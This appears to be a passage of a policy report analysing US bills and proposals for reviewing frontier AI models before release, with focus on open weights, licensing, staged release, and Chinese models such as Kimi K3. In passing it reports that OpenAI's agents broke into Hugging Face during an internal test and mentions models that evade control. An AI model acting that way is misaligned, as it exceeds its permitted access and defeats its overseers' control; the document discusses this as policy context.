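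Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would require NSA review of the models it covers, under regulations from the Commerce Department. Developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

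The NSA would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes one possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without them if the government missed its deadline.

American drug law once had a similar provision. From 1938, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was still holding it up in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new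 drug until the FDA approved it.

A deadline still has advantages. The earlier worked example, in which a model brought a total benefit of 2 and had a 5 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm of 30, can show how accurate and punctual a review has to be. Let w be the share of the benefit that the public loses by waiting, and s the share of dangerous models that the review stops. If the testers never reject a safe model, review is better than immediate release when:

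**0.95 × 2(1 − w) + 0.05 × (1 − s) × [2(1 − w) − 30] > 0.5**

If newer models replace this one after a year, a 60-day review removes about a sixth of the model's benefit. The review is worthwhile if it stops at least 24 per cent of dangerous models. For a 30-day review, the threshold is 12 per cent. If the NSA's tests could detect 80 per cent of dangerous models, the NSA would need to finish only about three in ten of its 60-day reviews on time. With no deadline, even a perfect review would do more harm than good if it took longer than about nine months.

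With these invented figures, a short review that sometimes runs late is much better than none. But the models released before their review is finished are likely to be the unfamiliar ones that take longest to test, and those may also be the most dangerous. Congress could reduce this problem with a different rule for open weights. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model as a closed service but would have to keep the weights private until the review was finished. The public would get much of the benefit, and the developer could still withdraw the model.

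The bill would also require a new review after a substantial modification. This is practical for a closed model because only the developer can change it. But anyone can modify an open-weight model, so the regulations would have to either exempt most of the people who do or require thousands of them to apply to the NSA.

### A power to block

Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger power in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. It would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

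The negotiators had not agreed how far the power to block a release should go or who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. Nobody had published a text, so there was no stated deadline for the reviewer or treatment of open weights. A blocking power suits open-weight models well in principle, because the government would use it while the developer still had the only copy. Whether it would work in practice depends on how the dispute about testing is resolved.

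An earlier Senate bill would have created an office to review models for national security risks and would have prohibited developers from deploying risky ones. Senators proposed it in December 2024, and it is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

### Whether a shutdown order can reach downloaded copies

Two House bills rely mainly on powers to intervene when something goes wrong. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. It developed from a June draft that would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo independent audits (*Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The bill kept the audits and added a duty to report incidents.

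According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". An order issued before release could keep the weights private, but a later one could stop only the developer's own service, not the copies on other people's machines. The Secretary would therefore need to know about the danger before release, and an audit or incident report might not come in time.

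Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the full text, gave a first assessment in *AI #179 Part 2*. He wrote that a new under secretary would be responsible for enforcement, and that if that official chose not to act, nobody else could, including the states. He also noted that the heaviest requirements would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. That would protect small developers of open models, but a small company could still publish something dangerous.

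The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill was a response to that attack, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow down or stop the system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

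Developers of open-weight models could not comply with this shutdown requirement because they cannot stop a copy on someone else's computer, so applying it to them would in effect ban open release. The bill mostly avoids this by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers the system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A developer that has just published a model for free has earned nothing from it. A cloud company might eventually earn enough by selling access to an open model, but copies elsewhere would keep running even if it obeyed a shutdown order.

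The bill might not apply to the attack that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

### The bills after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by the beginning of December 2026.

| Proposal | Test before release | If the model fails | If the reviewer is late | Last reported position |
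|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | By federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No power to stop release | Developer may go ahead | Framework final since August but unpublished |
| American AI Security Act | By the NSA | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations | Developer may go ahead | With two House committees |
| Senate draft | Tester in dispute | Government may block release | Undecided | Under negotiation in September |
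| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, with no federal test of each model | Emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | No fixed review | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Shutdown order after an incident | No fixed review | With the House Homeland Security Committee |

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth most senior post, which should help him reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass in time.

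Trahan may continue without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes to the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The Senate draft will lose an advantage because two of its three negotiators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, will no longer be majority leader and chair of the responsible committee.

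Larger majorities do not guarantee a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. A compulsory review would therefore need Republican support and probably the signature of Trump, whose order ruled out licensing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to writing the strong version of the timing argument into law. Crowell & Moring report that it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The longer the government took to build the agency, the longer the pause would last and the more the public would lose.

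### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. He did not say who should run the tests, set a deadline or say what should happen if a model failed. He thought open-weight models might be riskier, but wanted tests to show whether they were and whether developers could reduce the risk.

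His proposal fits open-weight models better than the August framework does, because they would go through the same check as closed models before their developers lost control of them. The standard for passing could still be stricter for open-weight models, since a company might safely offer a model through a service it monitors even if the same model would be too dangerous to publish.

OpenAI's position was less consistent. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were both sceptical of open models. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed OpenAI among the dozens of companies that had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI's two positions do not necessarily conflict, because a company can support open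 models and still want the strongest ones tested.

OpenAI published a detailed proposal in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the proposal would require CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models but would not let it block a release. The developer could proceed if CAISI was late. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. OpenAI also wanted private organisations to assess developers, but Khan thought the government might do this faster and more independently because there were only about five leading developers.

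On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for national AI safety rules, including common testing methods, independent assessment, incident reports and compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such evaluations could stop a developer from deploying a model that evades control. They would be less useful against misuse of an open-weight model, because a user can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

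Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, share Howard's worry that such rules could entrench the largest companies. A high capability threshold would exempt small developers, but the rules would still apply to a company trying to publish a model as strong as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the regulator agrees, whereas a review with a deadline lets the release go ahead unless someone objects in time. Markus Anderljung and colleagues examined licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the white paper that Howard was answering. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and ways to enforce the standards. One way was to require a licence to deploy such a model widely, and possibly to develop it.

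The details of a licensing law determine which open models it would affect. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a draft law with tiers of requirements based on computing power. Its paper *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) applied the proposal to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and found that Meta would have had to register the model in advance and run basic tests. Meta would not have needed a full licence, because it trained the model with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that triggered one.

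Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell compared licensing with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug company runs trials that meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. They thought that simply copying this system would suit advanced AI poorly because the regulated product is hard to define, many possible harms are unknown, risks can spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for the final product. They suggested that regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation while tests improved.

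These problems are worse for open weights, because others can modify a model after its release and keep their copies even if its approval is withdrawn. A pill, by contrast, stays the same after approval, and the company can stop making it if the FDA withdraws that approval. A body licensing open-weight models would therefore have to judge in advance what others could do with a model, and it could not reverse the release if it judged wrong.

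Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects an FDA-style system in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one agency could handle such a wide range of risks or resist pressure from the industry and its opponents. He also thinks doing nothing is unlikely to work, and would have private organisations verify many of developers' safety claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposed regulator would be a compromise between an FDA-style agency and private verification. The Straits Times compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American brokers under government oversight.

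AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to earlier proposals in Congress that would have made it a crime to upload, or even download, an unlicensed open model. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would be enough. Regulators would need reasonably firm evidence and would have to weigh the benefits. This standard is compatible with testing before release, since somebody has to produce the evidence. Without compulsory tests, though, a model that nobody had checked could be released by default. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, Mowshowitz similarly argues that a law cannot both allow anyone to publish any model and prevent a catastrophe caused by one.

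### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Licensing in the United States might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's export licensing rules unlawfully restrained it in advance. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any second ruling. In 2001 another appeals court also treated code as speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program for unlocking DVDs because the law was aimed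 at what the code did.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. A rule based on dangerous capability also resembles the rule the court upheld in the DVD case. A licence that depended on the political views in a model's output would be harder to defend.

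If courts treat model weights as speech, whether a law can delay their release will depend partly on its review procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves to justify a ban, and allow a prompt judicial ruling. The American AI Security Act sets a time limit for review and permits release if the NSA misses it, which would probably help the law meet such a standard. That permission could therefore keep the law from being struck down, even though it weakens the review of open-weight models more than any other provision. A rule that kept weights private until the NSA finished would protect better against misuse but would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, unless the NSA had to ask a judge for more time.

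### Opening a model in stages

Developers can also delay the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights even when no law requires them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

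OpenAI used the nine months to work with outside researchers and watch what people did with the smaller versions. But in August two recent graduates published their own model of the same size as OpenAI's full version, so the public did not have to wait for OpenAI. The smaller versions were also an imperfect guide to the full one, because a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacks.

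A newer method varies who can use the model, rather than the model's size. Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed starting with a monitored service and ending with the release of the full weights. It would widen access only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. If a problem appears at an early stage, the developer can withhold the weights while it looks for a remedy. The developer faces no outside deadline, but nobody can force it to stop either.

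Offering a model through a monitored service first suits open-weight releases because publication comes last. It also provides some evidence of actual use, which Gans considered essential for harms that laboratories cannot reproduce. It reveals less about determined attackers, who can avoid the service and wait for the weights. Testers still have to examine an altered version of the model before the developer publishes the weights.

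In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they or others could effectively reduce the risks. The paper calls for common standards because one company may now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The tiers would also distinguish between open models, which vary greatly in size. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others.

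The burden of proof is the most debatable part. Özcan and colleagues call for evidence of safety before a powerful model becomes open, while AI Frontiers calls for evidence of danger before the government restricts it. The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they were for several models that developers treated as dangerous only as a precaution. One compromise is to require evidence of safety only for models above a capability threshold and leave the rest unrestricted.

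### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer delays deployment, or even further development, if a model reaches a named dangerous ability before the matching safeguards are ready. For an open-weight model, keeping the weights private could be one of those safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in a 2024 paper. It is a developer's own version of the if-then rules that Bommasani's group suggested for governments.

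When a model's abilities, rather than a date, trigger a hold, a developer can publish models below the threshold while the government prepares rules for stronger ones. Once a legislature has adopted such a rule and the tests exist, a hold can begin the day a model fails one.

The threshold for open release needs a safety margin. Suppose experts consider a score of 50 on some test dangerous, and users can typically raise an open model's score by 10 points through fine-tuning and better tools. A developer should keep the weights private if the original model scores at least 40, or if the testers' own altered version reaches 50. A closed model with the same score might be safe to offer because its developer can watch for improvements and withdraw it.

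At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, voluntarily agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Özcan and colleagues (2025) complain that Meta nevertheless published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not require a public assessment, but without one, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had found the models safe or had not tested them properly.

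A government could make the promise enforceable by requiring the tests, giving the results to an independent body and allowing that body to order a hold. The American AI Security Act includes much of this, though developers and the NSA would need to know in advance which findings would justify a hold. Otherwise the NSA would have to set the threshold during the 30 days, while a developer waiting to publish argued for a higher one.

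### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

Most of these designs are meant to stop dangerous releases. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by three researchers at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also seeks to increase the number of safe releases. Leading American developers have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the paper's proposal, only companies that promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule would get this protection, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

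A company that did not want the protection could stay out. One that joined would submit its model to the evaluators and publish the weights if the model passed. If the model failed, the company would have to keep the weights private. The researchers accept that suitable models may be hard to find, because each must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of limited use to rivals trying to copy the company's best work.

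The bargain gives companies a reason to cooperate with testing even without a general licensing requirement. But a company that wanted the antitrust protection and disliked publishing its models could gain from failing the evaluation. Evaluators would therefore need to check whether companies were exaggerating a model's dangers as well as hiding them, and Congress would have to decide whether a company kept its protection after repeated failures. A fixed schedule also creates pressure to pass a doubtful model when a release is due. With open weights, it would be safer to delay the release or require the company to publish an older model that had already passed.

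## Releases that one country's rules do not reach

Congress can order an American developer to wait, but a Chinese company can publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Critics of the strong version of the timing argument say that holding releases back in one country achieves little, because the harm still happens and the benefits go to whoever did not wait. David Sacks made this objection to Amodei's call for compulsory testing. He wrote that a "DMV for AI" (after the office that issues American driving licences) would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Harris had already conceded in 2023 that developers could get round national rules.

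The earlier worked example helps separate the claim about harm from the claim about benefits. In that example, a model with a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and a 5 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm of 30 was worth 0.5 if released at once and 0.95 if held for one period to learn whether it would cause the harm. Now suppose that, with probability q, a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model just as the wait begins.

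If people at home can use the foreign model, they get the same benefits and face the same risk as if a domestic developer had released one. That outcome is worth 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is never less than 0.5. The delay may achieve nothing, but it does not leave the public worse off.

If the government also bans the foreign model until its tests are finished, people lose the first period's benefit and still bear the risk. That outcome is worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, and waiting is better than immediate release only if q is below 30 per cent.

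The claim about benefits adds another loss from waiting. If a fifth of the total benefit came from making the product at home, and customers never returned from the foreign supplier, a foreign release would leave the country with 0.1 even without a ban. Waiting would then be right only if q were below about 53 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how likely an equivalent foreign release is during the wait.

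### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity and that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

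K3 came close to the best closed models in ordinary professional work. It scored 1,687 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, compared with 1,815 for Claude Fable 5, about 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1,600 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026).

Government testers found a wider gap in cyberattack ability. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch. K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

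The testers also asked K3 to turn 41 known browser flaws into exploits. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models achieved in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access, though their simulation had no defenders.

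After K3's release, holding back an American open model that was no better than K3 at cyberattacks would have protected almost nobody. But the release does not show that foreign developers could already match the strongest closed models at cyberattacks, the capability that worried governments most. K3's high score in office work was a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

### The accusations over chips and copying

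American officials reacted mainly to how Moonshot had built K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the company had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, he also said Moonshot had gained access to advanced chips, both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

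In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains another model on the answers, which takes much less computing power than training it to have the same skills from scratch. Many developers distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid others to distill theirs and accuse several Chinese companies of doing so.

Moonshot denied the accusation, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of a CNN report. China's government also rejected claims that Chinese developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened reprisals for any penalties, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *What Chinese AI model Kimi's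 success says about the next phase*. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded publicly about the chips by late July.

If the accusations are true, Chinese open models depend on American chips and American closed models, and the US government can try to cut off both. Officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying therefore undermine the objection that American rules can do nothing about Chinese releases. The objection is stronger if Moonshot's denial is true.

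### The proposed ban and the industry letter

By late July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, described a less direct method, in which agencies could warn of, for example, possible hidden flaws in Chinese models so that banks and other regulated companies would avoid them. Sacks called this use of regulatory uncertainty "completely unacceptable", and Ball later said he had been making a prediction rather than a recommendation, according to News Anyway.

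On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and leave the market to a few very large companies.

Two days later, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They accepted that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

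The signatories did not say what would make a restriction premature or when one might be justified. Someone could sign the letter and still think governments should develop tests now, which is all the weak version of the timing argument requires.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading developers of closed models, were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic had still not signed.

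Each side accused the other of protecting its business. Such interests explain the companies' positions but don't show which one is right. Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) points out that the signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Meta and Mistral build open models. Some signatories, including the food delivery company DoorDash, also use Chinese models.

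In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei rejected a ban on use by legitimate American businesses, for reasons that have little to do with competition. He argued that the ban would not affect people planning a cyberattack or a biological attack, because they are unlikely to be such businesses. It also would not stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its own army, which worries him more.

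He disputed the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the reverse was at least as likely. He asked for the compulsory tests described earlier, chip controls, and action against large-scale distillation. The last two would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so self-interest may still have influenced his position even though he rejected a ban.

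### American use of Chinese models

In November, a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party further supported the claim that benefits move abroad. The committees found that American companies were widely using Chinese open-weight models, and attributed this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-leading performance. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on an earlier Kimi model.

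Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and that in August 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter cannot count requests to models that companies run on their own machines, so this figure may understate the use of open-weight models. However, a service for switching between models probably attracts price-conscious customers, so its figures may not represent American business as a whole.

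The two Republican chairmen compared this with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen's timing argument was about dependence on a supplier rather than misuse. They expected Chinese models to be harder to remove than radios on towers, because other companies adapt and rename the models and build them into products.

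Uren thought the investigation vague about the security risks of using Chinese models. He was more impressed by its proposal for a national programme to build American open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the programme would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Such access would amount to permission to distil those models.

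These findings are an argument against holding back all American open models, since many customers would switch to Chinese ones. They are a much weaker argument against holding back only the most dangerous models, because a company that wants cheap customer support does not need a model that can write exploits. It could keep using an American model below the capability threshold.

### What each measure could do

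Governments can act on a foreign open-weight model in several ways. Each can still have some effect after publication, but none can recall the copies people have downloaded.

| Measure | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow the training of the model | Make the largest models harder to run abroad |
| Action against distillation | Cuts off a cheap source of training data | Sanctions may deter the next attempt |
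| Limits on hosting | Reduce the market the developer can expect | Stop American cloud companies from serving the model |
| Government purchasing rules | Give developers a reason to pass tests | Keep the model out of government systems |
| Ban on use | Also reduces the expected market | Stops law-abiding companies in that country |

Amodei thinks chip controls are the most direct measure, because China cannot make enough advanced chips itself. In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of gaining this kind of access through Thailand. But Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reports that analysts think K3 exposed the limits of the controls. If Moonshot did evade the controls, K3 shows that they were poorly enforced, but it doesn't show how well they would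 work if fully enforced.

Chip controls could delay the next powerful Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to publish the weights. Moonshot had too few chips to serve all its customers, and publishing K3's weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips might prefer to sell access and keep the weights private.

The US government can also control exports of the models themselves, as it did in June with the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only at the right points. An order like June's could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. If the government used such an order to keep an American company from publishing, it would probably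 face the free-speech challenge described earlier.

Limits on hosting could affect K3 more than most open models, because few users own enough chips to run it. Just Security suggests using a Commerce Department programme that screens foreign technology. In 2024 the department used it to ban the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 the department applied it to a whole category of products, connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian technology. A similar rule could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models, but hosts in other countries could still offer them.

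Purchasing rules are narrower and easier to adopt. An order made public in October removed DeepSeek's models from federal civilian systems. The House chairmen want to extend this to all Chinese-developed models, and to cover federal contractors and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure as well, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Purchasing rules can also spread good tests. American standards for protecting sensitive information began as guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts, and Just Security thinks standards for testing models could develop the same way. It estimates that a strong CAISI that regularly tested Chinese models would cost $60 million a year.

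A ban on use can protect people from faults in the model itself. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely flawed code when a prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. Companies that obeyed the ban would avoid this problem, but they would also lose cheap models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that researchers would be badly hurt by losing access to Chinese models.

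Bans do almost nothing about deliberate misuse. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites public reports, someone used a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The account does not establish that the attacker needed that model, so it is unclear how much the model added to the risk. But someone willing to break into a bank is unlikely to have obeyed a ban on using the model.

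### What a shared rule would need

Because these measures leave so much uncovered, Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to it. Governments would first have to agree on what to test. Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

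A rule about AGI would also raise disagreement over what the term means. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that the Chinese term, "general AI", refers more to goals such as raising factory productivity than to rivalling human thought. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can attack a defended network without help.

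Britain and the United States have shown that two governments can test a model together quickly. They and eight other governments already share testing methods through an international network. But K3's hosting arrangements limited their joint assessment to a small set of tests, and neither country's institute could have delayed the release of the weights.

Governments could check compliance with a rule on open releases more easily than with a limit on secret military work. Anyone can see when weights go online, and any government can download them and repeat the tests the developer claims to have run. Repeating the tests would expose a false report, but only after the model could no longer be recalled.

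To prevent a dangerous release, testers need access to the model beforehand. Developers are unlikely to hand unpublished weights to a rival government, but a shared rule could require every developer of a powerful open model to offer it as a service for a fixed period first, as Moonshot chose to do with K3. Foreign testers could examine the model during that period, though they would learn less than they would with the weights, because they could not fine-tune it as an attacker later might. Each country could instead test its own developers' models by an agreed method and exchange the results, but it would have to trust the other's results until the weights were published.

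China's government brought in its chatbot rules within four months in 2023, so it could probably impose a review of open releases faster than most countries. Sacks's prediction that China will not accept similar constraints is therefore about its leaders' willingness rather than their ability.

China has sent mixed signals about open releases. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and in July President Xi Jinping presented China as a benefactor of open-source AI. Chinese developers also use open releases to reach customers abroad. Yet the US House Homeland Security Committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did so by keeping their weights private, even for commercial or military reasons, other countries would have more time to prepare. Z.ai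 delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, a small sign that at least one Chinese company accepts safety as a reason to wait.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help one government warn the other about a dangerous model or an attack in progress. An agreement to test models before publication would require much more of both governments, because each would have to delay its own companies' releases. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, since an epidemic would threaten China too.

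A rule agreed between the two countries would cover most of the strongest open models of 2026, but might not cover most of those of 2030. As it gets cheaper to match a given ability, developers in more countries will be able to match it. Each of those countries would also have to join, or the rule's protection would not last as long.

### How much of the strong version survives

If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, the objection defeats the strong version of the timing argument, because a government that holds back its own companies' models gives up benefits without preventing harm. The objection also defeats the idea that one country should hold back releases for the years needed to build a complete regulatory system, because open models elsewhere have recently followed the best closed ones within months.

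The argument that foreign releases would undercut a national hold is much weaker when the held model would be ahead of every open model in the world. Suppose an American developer could publish such a model in January and the first foreign equivalent would otherwise appear in July. Holding the American model could delay the open release of a model this capable by up to six months, even if the hold lasted longer. That is enough time to finish a set of tests or repair important software. Publishing in January would give the weights to foreign developers, who could use them to improve their own models, so an early release can move benefits abroad too.

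Zuckerberg's January 2024 plan was closer to the second case. If Meta had reached AGI first and published it, no foreign developer would have had an equivalent, and American rules could have delayed its spread. Hall's objection to that release therefore holds, at least until a foreign developer catches up.

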